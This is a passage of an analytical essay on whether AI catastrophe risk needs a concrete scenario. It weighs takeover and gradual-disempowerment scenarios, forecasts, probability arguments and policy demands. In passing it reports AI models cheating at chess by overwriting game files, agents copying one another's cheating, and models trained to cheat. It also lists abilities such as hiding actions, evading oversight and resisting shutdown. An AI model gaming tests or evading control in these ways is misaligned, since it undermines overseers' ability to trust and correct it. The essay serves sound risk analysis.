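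Q can fall even when a safeguard makes both recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophes less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 4 percent chance of a catastrophe from which people would recover and a 1 percent chance of one from which they would not. P(C) is then 5 percent and Q is 80 percent. A new safeguard prevents three-quarters of the recoverable catastrophes but only a tenth of the others, which lowers the chances to 1 percent and 0.9 percent. Q falls to about 53 percent, so anyone who judged the safeguard by the chance of recovery alone would wrongly reject it.

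Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers of their own into the formula and say they have no validated chain of events leading to a permanent outcome. They propose measuring narrower quantities, such as how likely people are to notice a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how likely they are to stop it once they have noticed. Some of these measurements are already possible. For example, Anthropic reran its monitors on transcripts of the 2026 incidents. But success against present systems may not carry over to more capable ones, and recovery from a local failure is weak evidence about recovery from a global one.

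### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story of how AI might develop from 2025 onwards. The fictional company OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which companies and countries race ahead until AI systems take over, and another in which there is a slowdown and a better outcome. The team wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the one before, then discarded the result and did it again. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

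The early part of the AI 2027 scenario was testable because it included dates and figures. In February 2026, the scenario team's own organisation, the AI Futures Project, compared these with actual events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
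| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The team estimated that measurable progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Most of their descriptive predictions were on track, including that people would use AI agents widely for programming but much less as personal assistants. If the slower pace continued, the period from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

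The grade depends on the method. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75 percent. Progress in the length of programming task that AI can complete reliably was either 104 or 66 percent of the expected pace, depending on whether the expected pace comes from the graph published with the scenario or from the team's own model. The two differ because the graph contained an error.

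In February, one of the clearest shortfalls relative to the scenario was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but by November this had apparently reversed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down, a company could do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the estimate on which this forecast depends.

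The team's forecasts have moved considerably in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could match people generally or set off an intelligence explosion. It was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 when the scenario appeared that April, and the end of 2029 by August. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, his median for the full automation of programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of task that AI could handle was doubling about every four months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged a serious weakness in that measure, which is that nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before a company could do without human programmers. They therefore began using revenue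 and the speed-up in programming as well.

The team chose 2027 for the scenario because they considered it the single most likely year, although they thought a later date more likely than not. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by co-author Scott Alexander, suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

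El Louadi dismissed the scenario in November 2025 as speculative extrapolation and argued that human researchers had originated every major advance of the previous three years. METR's estimate a year later greatly weakens that argument, although AI that speeds up human research is still not the sustained, independent self-improvement that El Louadi said was missing. The record so far supports the scenario's account of money, programming and faster research. It hardly tests the later claims that very capable systems will have goals their developers did not intend and will be able to take over, because either ending could follow from the same events in 2026.

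### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe without a takeover. In Jedlička's summary (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), AI systems become better than people at more and more jobs, until the economy does not need human workers or decision-makers. AI-generated material increasingly shapes culture. Governments run by AI become efficient but no longer answer to citizens. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and eventually people cannot reverse the process.

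Jedlička mainly objects that this account leaves out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. Every feedback loop in it makes the situation worse, and the public is mostly passive, apart from a possible revolt that AI-assisted security forces suppress. Yet English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also thinks the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese government's control over its economy would lead to different outcomes, so a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

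A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose people lose a tenth of the important decisions they still control each year. After twenty years they control about 12 percent, and the share keeps falling towards zero. Now suppose they also take back 5 percent of whatever they have lost each year. If h is the share they control, it stops falling when losses equal gains:

0.1 × h = 0.05 × (1 − h)

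which gives h = 1/3. A modest amount of resistance turns a complete loss into a partial one.

But people's power to resist may depend on how much control they still have. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, so it would lose its force in an economy that no longer needed them. If gains shrink in proportion to the share people still control, they become 0.05 × h × (1 − h), which is always less than the loss of 0.1 × h, and the share falls to zero after all. The historical cases don't show which model is right. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and their employers still needed human labour.

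Resistance could also create dangers. Jedlička argues that the expectation of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, just as a bank can fail because customers expect it to and withdraw their money. The critique therefore gives good reasons to doubt a smooth, worldwide decline, but it doesn't show that the overall risk is lower. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, anyone who claims that disempowerment would be permanent must also explain why people could never take back control, and a long period without control doesn't prove that they couldn't.

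### One story and the class it belongs to

All these scenarios are single examples of larger classes, and a story can be extremely improbable when its class is not. Take a story in which an AI gains control in ten steps. At one step it gets money by fraud, although theft or paid work would have done just as well. Suppose that each step has a 40 percent chance of happening exactly as the story describes, given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

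0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 9,500. But suppose that each step has a 90 percent chance of happening in one way or another. The probability that an AI gains control by some version of the ten steps is then

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

which is over 3,000 times higher. The 90 percent is as invented as the rest, and with 60 percent the result would be only 0.6 percent. The probability of the story therefore gives almost no information about the probability of the class. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments add a further complication, since vivid detail can make even the story seem likelier than it is.

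If better banking controls made fraud impossible, the story could no longer happen. Provided no other source of money became more likely as a result, the chance of the AI getting money would fall from 90 to 50 percent, and the probability of the class would fall from 35 to about 19 percent. Ruling out one detail therefore removes less of the risk than it may appear. A defence that blocked every source of money would reduce the probability of the class to zero, provided the AI needed money. Scenarios are useful for finding steps like this, which many stories share. The AI Futures Project has called for people to test AI policy proposals against concrete scenarios for a similar purpose.

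Scenarios can also suggest warning signs. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. People can test for each of these abilities without knowing which scenario will occur. Anthropic's four test incidents of 2026 involved access to real systems but no attempt at concealment.

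### Scenarios in the European code

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, in suitable number and detail. They must always consider loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then use the scenarios to model each risk, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words.

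The code appeared in July 2025 and remains voluntary. Companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to enforce those duties began in August 2026. The code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, but a company can write scenarios only for the risks it finds.

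## Whether it is reasonable to demand a concrete scenario

Under the European code, companies write scenarios for risks they have already identified. Many critics of AI risk want a concrete scenario earlier, before they will agree that a risk exists. They may want the scenario before anyone calls a catastrophe possible, before anyone gives it more than a negligible probability, before governments adopt costly policies against it, or before anyone funds research into it. These four demands need separate answers, because a good reason for refusing to ban a technology may not justify refusing to study it.

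### Pistols and pencils

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Hansson (2005) examined arguments about nanotechnology, which is engineering on the scale of molecules. Many claimed only that the technology could lead to something terrible and should therefore be stopped. Hansson calls these mere possibility arguments and thinks some are good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to their head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns that it might be loaded. The visitor should put the pistol down, even though nobody has any reason to think it is loaded or could explain how a cartridge got into it.

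People can invent such arguments without limit, since almost anything we do could start a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson therefore proposes two tests. The first, the test of alternative effects, is whether an opposite outcome is just as plausible. Insect-sized flying robots might carry out attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. The second, the test of alternative causes, is whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the technology. Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but any useful invention might do the same, so this is no special reason to stop nanotechnology.

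Ord and colleagues needed a test like this to defend their formula for argument errors. When Ord presented it at a conference in Oxford in 2008, Mangano objected that he could apply a one-in-a-thousand chance of error "to everything", according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance* of Gotterdammerung*. Ord replied that the correction was meant only for experiments that might threaten humanity's survival, which doesn't explain how to recognise one. Ord and colleagues give a better answer in their paper. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. A decision depends only on the difference

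P(disaster if you drop it) − P(disaster if you don't)

and this is zero when nothing distinguishes the two cases, however unsure we are about each.

A concrete mechanism is not enough to make a worry credible. Rob Adams illustrated this with the "pencilet" in a comment on Schneier's (2009) blog post, *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*. In his scenario, all matter tends to become pencils, and a pencil that hit the ground fast enough would convert the universe into pencils. If physicists' objections have a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong, and pencilets have a one in ten chance of being real in that case, the risk is one in a hundred thousand.

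The pencilet scenario has a mechanism, but nobody has any reason to believe in that mechanism. The one-in-ten figure is made up, and we could just as easily suppose that matter will turn into pencils unless people keep dropping pencils. Strangelets were different because physicists studying quarks already had reasons, unrelated to colliders, to think strange matter might be stable.

The same standard applies to reassuring stories. A blogger at America's Future, in *Why the world won't end, part 8*, suggested that without the LHC people might miss physics they will need to avert some later calamity. This argument fails Hansson's second test, since any research might turn out to be the research we needed. Hansson makes the same objection to the claim that nanotechnology will give us cheap desalination, because nobody knows which technology will provide it.

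By these tests, advanced AI is a more serious concern than a pencil. Not building it would prevent people from losing control of it, but might also allow some other disaster that AI would have prevented. These risks have to be weighed against each other, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson, 2011) adds three signs that a possibility deserves serious attention: novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems. An AI takeover would show all three, but so would a fire in the atmosphere, which turned out to be impossible.

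It is therefore unreasonable to demand a scenario before calling an AI catastrophe possible. Critics concede very little by accepting this, because so many things are possible.

### Estimates without a method

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. The second is to calculate from a theory that both sides trust. Sherlock Holmes, for example, can give exact odds of catching a suspect because he has worked out that the man is smashing six busts of Napoleon to find a jewel. The third is to offer a personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither similar cases nor an adequate theory for human extinction by AI, which leaves personal judgement.

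A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022 shows how far such judgements differ. AI experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group (2022) | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
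| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert's estimate of the risk was eight times the median superforecaster's, and few people changed their minds. These forecasts are four years old, and AI has improved so much since then that the same people might answer differently.

The participants did have scenarios. Some suggested that an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control. Others imagined it accidentally wiping out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor regard these scenarios as speculation that anyone could produce. A concrete scenario would therefore not satisfy them, because they are asking for a record of past events or a tested theory.

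They also don't think we can use forecasters' past scores to decide whom to believe. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who has the same knowledge but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better if the two predict different events. If both predict the same events, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, because luck would affect both scores alike. No one has a record even that long, so their conclusion stands, and someone who overstates the probability of rare disasters a hundredfold could still have an excellent reputation.

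People who organise forecasts reply that everybody acts on guesses about the future, and that a number is easier to challenge than a phrase such as "very unlikely". They can point to some successes. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to about 70 percent by 11 February 2022, while commentators still disagreed. Russia invaded on 24 February. But wars have many precedents and that question was settled within months, so the success is weak evidence that anyone can forecast extinction.

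Narayanan and Kapoor establish that nobody has a reliable figure for the risk, but not that the risk is negligible. Calling it negligible is also an estimate and would need its own basis.

### Worry about what nobody can check

Thorstad, whom Pierson and Gibert interviewed in *David Thorstad* (2025), thinks the published estimates are too high as well as uncertain. He describes a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable". People worried that asteroids, volcanoes, climate change or nuclear war would wipe out humanity, but when researchers looked closely, they found that each was very unlikely to do so. Those most worried about extinction now focus chiefly on engineered pandemics and AI, which are much harder to investigate. Thorstad thinks we should doubt these fears because the risks that researchers could check turned out to be so small.

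His interviewers compared this to a puzzle about an author who believes every sentence in a book but is sure that the book contains a mistake. If one of fifty sentences must be false and the first forty-nine are true, the last one looks very suspicious. Thorstad answered that the cases differ because we don't know that some catastrophe has to destroy humanity this century.

How much the earlier false alarms should reassure us depends on why we were worried. Suppose five dangers each seem to have a 10 percent chance of being real, and researchers then rule out four of them.

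- If we knew that at least one was real, the fifth would now be certain.
- If the five had nothing to do with one another, the fifth would still stand at 10 percent.
- If all five figures came from the same instinct, the fifth should fall. Say there is an even chance that the instinct is sound, in which case each danger has a 20 percent chance of being real, or worthless, in which case none is. Four false alarms then bring the fifth down to about 6 percent.

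The last case seems closest to what Thorstad has in mind, and it supports him about the direction of the change. But 6 percent is far from negligible. A much lower figure would require many more false alarms or a stronger reason to think that those false alarms share a flaw with the fear about AI.

It can also make sense to worry most about whatever is hardest to study, even while expecting to be reassured. Suppose that a thorough investigation of AI would lower someone's estimate from 10 to 1 percent nine times in ten, and raise it to 91 percent the rest of the time. Before the investigation, the right estimate is still

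0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%

The difficulty of studying AI may well explain why it tops the list of worries, but this doesn't mean the worry is mistaken.

### Predicting a defeat without knowing the moves

In the chapter "We'd Lose" of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligent AI (further reading is in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Resources for Chapter 6*). Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book, notes that they repeatedly use chess as an analogy. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will do it, and a beginner who could predict all the grandmaster's moves would be a grandmaster too. If the comparison is right, critics who demand the steps of an AI takeover are demanding something that nobody can have even when the outcome is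 certain.

In chess one can put a number on this confidence. Players have Elo ratings, and if d is the difference between two ratings, the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal has a rating of about 1100, and the chess program Stockfish 14 has one of about 3549. The Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million of winning. The formula uses no information about the moves, but the ratings come from a great many games with undisputed results. The chess parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* uses the same kind of confidence against a Mr Humman, who explains at length why a stronger player has only a slight advantage over him. He declines when a young woman asks whether he would like to bet a lot of money on winning.

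Mathematics provided a newer example in 2026, when AI systems solved famous open problems by routes that nobody had listed beforehand. Anyone who had followed the systems' rising scores on hard mathematics tests could have expected some such results without knowing the proofs, but not which problems would be solved. As in chess, forecasters had a record to extrapolate from and a clear way to tell success from failure.

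An AI takeover has no such record, and the two sides wouldn't start with equal forces. titotal tested how much the forces matter by removing some of Stockfish's pieces.

| Pieces removed from Stockfish | titotal's wins |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 1.3 million (calculated) |
| One rook | About 2% |
| Two bishops | About 50% |
| The queen | About 90% |

Some of these figures come from very few games, as titotal played ten with the queen removed and apparently only four without the bishops. Still, an amateur can beat the strongest player in the world with one extra piece, which shows that intelligence doesn't always win. The value of such an advantage also depends on knowing how to use it. As a child, titotal used to lose to his father even when his father played without a queen.

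An opponent could, however, be more dangerous than Stockfish, which picks the moves that would be best against a perfect player. A grandmaster a piece down might instead set traps suited to a particular amateur. titotal also grants that war and politics involve secrets, betrayals and new inventions, all of which favour the cleverer side. An AI may also break the rules. Palisade Research told several AI models to beat Stockfish, and Fortune (2025) reports that some cheated, for example by overwriting the files that ran the game. They could do so only because the researchers had given them access to the command line, so this too depended on what people had given them.

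Understanding AI adds that the physicists and codebreakers who helped win the Second World War were cleverer than Roosevelt and Churchill but never took power from them. People facing a rogue AI could also ask other AI systems for advice, just as a chess player could match Stockfish by copying the moves of a second Stockfish. This defence works only if the advisers are reliable, but Vaid's agents often copied one another's cheating.

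People can often predict who will win a chess game from the players' ratings without predicting the moves, so it is possible to predict an outcome without knowing the steps. The same method can't be used to predict the outcome of a conflict between humans and AI, because nobody has equivalent ratings for the two sides or knows what position each would start from.

### What a failed search for a scenario would mean

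A missing scenario can still count as evidence. Suppose someone gives a danger a 10 percent chance of being real. If it is real, a thorough search would find a credible scenario 80 percent of the time. If it isn't, the search would still turn up something credible 20 percent of the time, because people can make bad stories convincing. When the search finds nothing, the probability that the danger is real falls to

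(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 2.7%

Now suppose the danger comes from something cleverer than the searchers, so they would find a real scenario only 30 percent of the time. Finding no scenario then lowers the probability only to about 9 percent. So the lack of a scenario is good evidence of safety only where people understand the possibilities well.

Researchers have described concrete scenarios for AI catastrophe. RAND's team could not rule out two of the three routes to extinction it examined, and others have published many more scenarios. Critics usually object that some steps in these scenarios are speculative. This is a fair criticism of those steps, but it does not set an upper limit on the overall probability of an AI catastrophe.

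For these reasons it is also unreasonable to insist on a concrete scenario before giving AI catastrophe more than a negligible probability. Critics may reasonably insist on some reason to think catastrophe is more likely with advanced AI than without it. There is no such reason in the case of the pencil, but for AI the reasons are the pressure to give capable systems more access, which Stix and colleagues describe, and the behaviour of models in tests. These reasons justify taking the risk seriously, but they are too weak to establish whether its probability is closer to 1 percent or 30 percent.

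### Childbed fever and power lines

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. Between 1841 and 1846 about 10 percent of the mothers in the doctors' clinic died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with under 4 percent in the midwives' clinic. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying something on their hands from the corpses they dissected. In May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and in 1848 only a little over 1 percent of the mothers in their clinic died.

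Many doctors still rejected the explanation. Semmelweis could not say what the invisible matter was or how it caused a fever, and most physicians did not accept that germs cause disease until decades later. His delay in publishing a full account, which did not appear until 1861, was another obstacle. But it was a deadly mistake to refuse to wash one's hands until the mechanism was known.

On current evidence, power lines have not caused the wave of cancers that people feared. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children around Denver who had died of cancer were more likely than others to have lived near wires carrying high currents. Nobody could explain how the wires' weak magnetic fields would damage a cell, and decades of experiments have failed to reveal a mechanism. Leukaemia does seem to be somewhat more common among the very few children who live with the strongest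 fields, though nobody has shown that the fields are to blame.

Neither alarm had an accepted mechanism, and only one was right, so people could not have used the lack of a mechanism to decide which to believe. They could have learned more from the data. Semmelweis found a large difference between two similar clinics, and it vanished when he removed the supposed cause. Wertheimer and Leeper found a weak association that other differences between households might explain. A detailed mechanism doesn't guarantee that an alarm is right either. In the interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad recalls that Yudkowsky and others once feared that tiny self-replicating robots would destroy humanity. This hasn't happened, although they could describe how it would.

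These cases can't show how often unexplained alarms prove correct, because there are too few of them and they are well known for how they ended. They also differ from AI, because Semmelweis could count deaths that had already happened and test a remedy on the next month's patients. Researchers can study small AI failures this way, but not a catastrophe that would happen only once.

### What costly policies need

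Semmelweis's colleagues should have needed little persuading to wash their hands, because it takes little effort. Moving a country's power lines would have been expensive, so it was right to ask for a stronger case. Narayanan and Kapoor apply their demand to policies that restrict people's freedom. They argue that a government owes people an explanation for such policies and should not base them on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restrictions on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden people and companies for a speculative benefit. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible.

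That seems right as a start. One reader of their essay pointed out, though, that a government should also check whether its policies would help if the risk is high. Policies chosen because they do no harm when the risk is low may be useless in that case.

Another reader noticed a more basic problem with relying on a probability alone. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and were sure people would deflect it. The chance of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection on those grounds. To judge a policy, we need to know how the risk would differ with and without it. People who estimate AI risk rarely make clear which precautions they are assuming.

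Something like a scenario is useful for choosing a policy, because a policy has to interrupt some process. How much detail the scenario needs depends on the policy. Guarding against stolen passwords helps only if the AI would use stolen passwords, so justifying it requires a fairly specific account of the danger. A halt to training more capable models would block many routes to catastrophe, including ones nobody has listed, but it would have far greater downsides, so justifying it would require a higher probability of catastrophe.

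Governments acted to protect the ozone layer before scientists fully understood how it was being damaged. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and they expected the damage to be gradual. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep hole over Antarctica that no model had predicted, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds. In September 1987, while scientists were still establishing what had caused the hole, governments agreed to cut production of the gases. The detailed mechanism mattered less because governments had a well-supported general cause, a measured harm and a policy that acted on the cause.

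Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. They can begin with inexpensive measures that are easy to reverse, decide in advance what observed harm would lead them to do more, and fund several approaches at once. Hansson recommends looking for a course of action that people could still defend in retrospect. After a disaster, a company or government would find it hard to defend having ignored an AI risk only because nobody could describe how it would happen. If no disaster came, a government would also find it hard to defend having stopped AI research based on a guess.

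It is reasonable to demand more than a mere possibility or an unsupported number before adopting a costly policy. The appropriate demand is for an account of what the policy would change and evidence that the change matters, which may be much less than a complete scenario.

### What research needs

Demanding a scenario before anyone does research is circular, because research is how people find scenarios or show that they fail. When Teller and his colleagues began to calculate, he had only the question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

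Research still uses money that could do good elsewhere. Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad whether somebody in 1930 could sensibly have tried to prepare for dangerous new technologies. Thorstad answered by imagining a rich foundation in the Great Depression that locks its grain store for the benefit of future people but can't tell the hungry crowd outside how it will help those future people. He added that a wealthy American foundation of that time might well have promoted eugenics.

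Some invented figures show how strong this objection is. Suppose that a charity can save a life for $5,000. A research programme costing $1 billion then has to do as much good as saving 200,000 lives. If an AI catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the programme must lower its probability by at least

200,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1/40,000

A $1 billion research programme would pay for itself by removing only one four-hundredth of a 1 percent risk, but it could not pay for itself even by removing all of a one-in-a-million risk. The case for research therefore depends on the size of the risk and how useful the work is likely to be. Doubt about either is not a reason to require a concrete scenario first, and a small study would cost far less than $1 billion.

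### Asking the same of claims that AI is safe

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen criticizes the case for AI risk as unscientific. He asks "What is the testable hypothesis?" and what would falsify it, and complains that the only answer he gets is that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen.

In "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen complains that people who fear an AI catastrophe don't say what would falsify their hypothesis, and mainly reply that no one can prove it won't happen. The complaint is fair against anyone who has no better answer. But Andreessen also describes AI as something that people own and control, like any other technology. This claim is about the future as well as the present, so critics can ask what would falsify it too. If the answer is that AI systems would have to escape people's control permanently, then the claim is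 no easier to test in time than the fear of catastrophe.

Optimists and pessimists about AI both leave out steps in their arguments. Koçak and colleagues reconstructed Yann LeCun's argument that the dangers are manageable. He argues that an AI that tries to manipulate somebody will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as clever and will work like a spam filter. He also argues that new discoveries will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a lasting advantage. This scenario for safety has gaps too. LeCun would need to explain, for instance, why the assistant would stay loyal to its user.

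Roman Yampolskiy makes the opposite demand, for proof of safety. He argues that a guarantee of permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. Probably nothing could meet that standard. Bridges don't, and the safety case for the LHC didn't. Demanding a perfect proof of safety is as unreasonable as demanding a complete disaster scenario.

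Narayanan and Kapoor state that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. As one of their readers objected, it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They treat the two sides differently because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify it. That principle is sound for deciding what governments may do, but it doesn't settle who has to show that a new AI model is safe, because a company that releases one may be imposing a risk on everybody else.

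Most activities have a long record of doing no great harm, so nobody needs to explain how they will stay safe. Very capable AI has no such record, so its developers can't presume it will be safe. It is fair to ask them how they expect to keep control of it, in about as much detail as they ask of their critics.

### What could take the place of a scenario

Cosmos Institute objects to overall estimates of doom partly because so little evidence constrains them. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, anyone could have used the same records to show that he was wrong. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5 percent can think of a new route to disaster and move to 7.5 percent without ever encountering evidence that contradicts either number.

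A general causal argument, which identifies conditions that make a catastrophe likely without saying what will set it off, can largely substitute for a concrete scenario. A fire inspector can say that a warehouse full of solvents with no sprinklers is likely to burn without predicting which spark will start the fire. But the inspector's confidence comes from the record of many other warehouses. The argument by Stix and colleagues has the same form but no such record, so its conditions need direct evidence. For example, people can check how much access companies give their AI systems and how often those systems act against instructions.

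It is easier to get evidence about the separate steps than about the whole. Researchers can test whether certain kinds of training make a model deceptive, whether models above some level of ability resist correction, and whether bad behaviour learned on one task spreads to others. Like the claim behind Anthropic's experiment with a model trained to cheat, each of these could turn out to be false.

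Such results don't by themselves give a probability of catastrophe. Early in the Covid pandemic, doctors could count hospital cases, feed them into a model and compare its forecasts with the deaths that followed. Nobody has a tested model linking cheating by an AI agent to the loss of human control. Evidence about the individual steps can still show which parts of the argument are weak and rule out routes to catastrophe that depend on a step that fails.

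People who disagree about the risk can also predict events that would precede a catastrophe. Suppose a worried person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and a sceptic puts it at one in a million. The worried person thinks it 80 percent likely that an AI-assisted attack will black out the American power grid for a day within ten years, and the sceptic gives this a 1 percent chance. Such a blackout would favour the worried person's view of what AI can do by 80 to 1. Ten years without one would favour the sceptic's view by about 5 to 1.

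The blackout would still leave the worried person's and the sceptic's estimates on the larger question more than a thousandfold apart. By the rules of probability, it could raise the worried person's estimate to at most 12.5 percent and the sceptic's to at most one in ten thousand. To come any closer, the sceptic would have to give up the view of AI that had made the blackout seem so unlikely.
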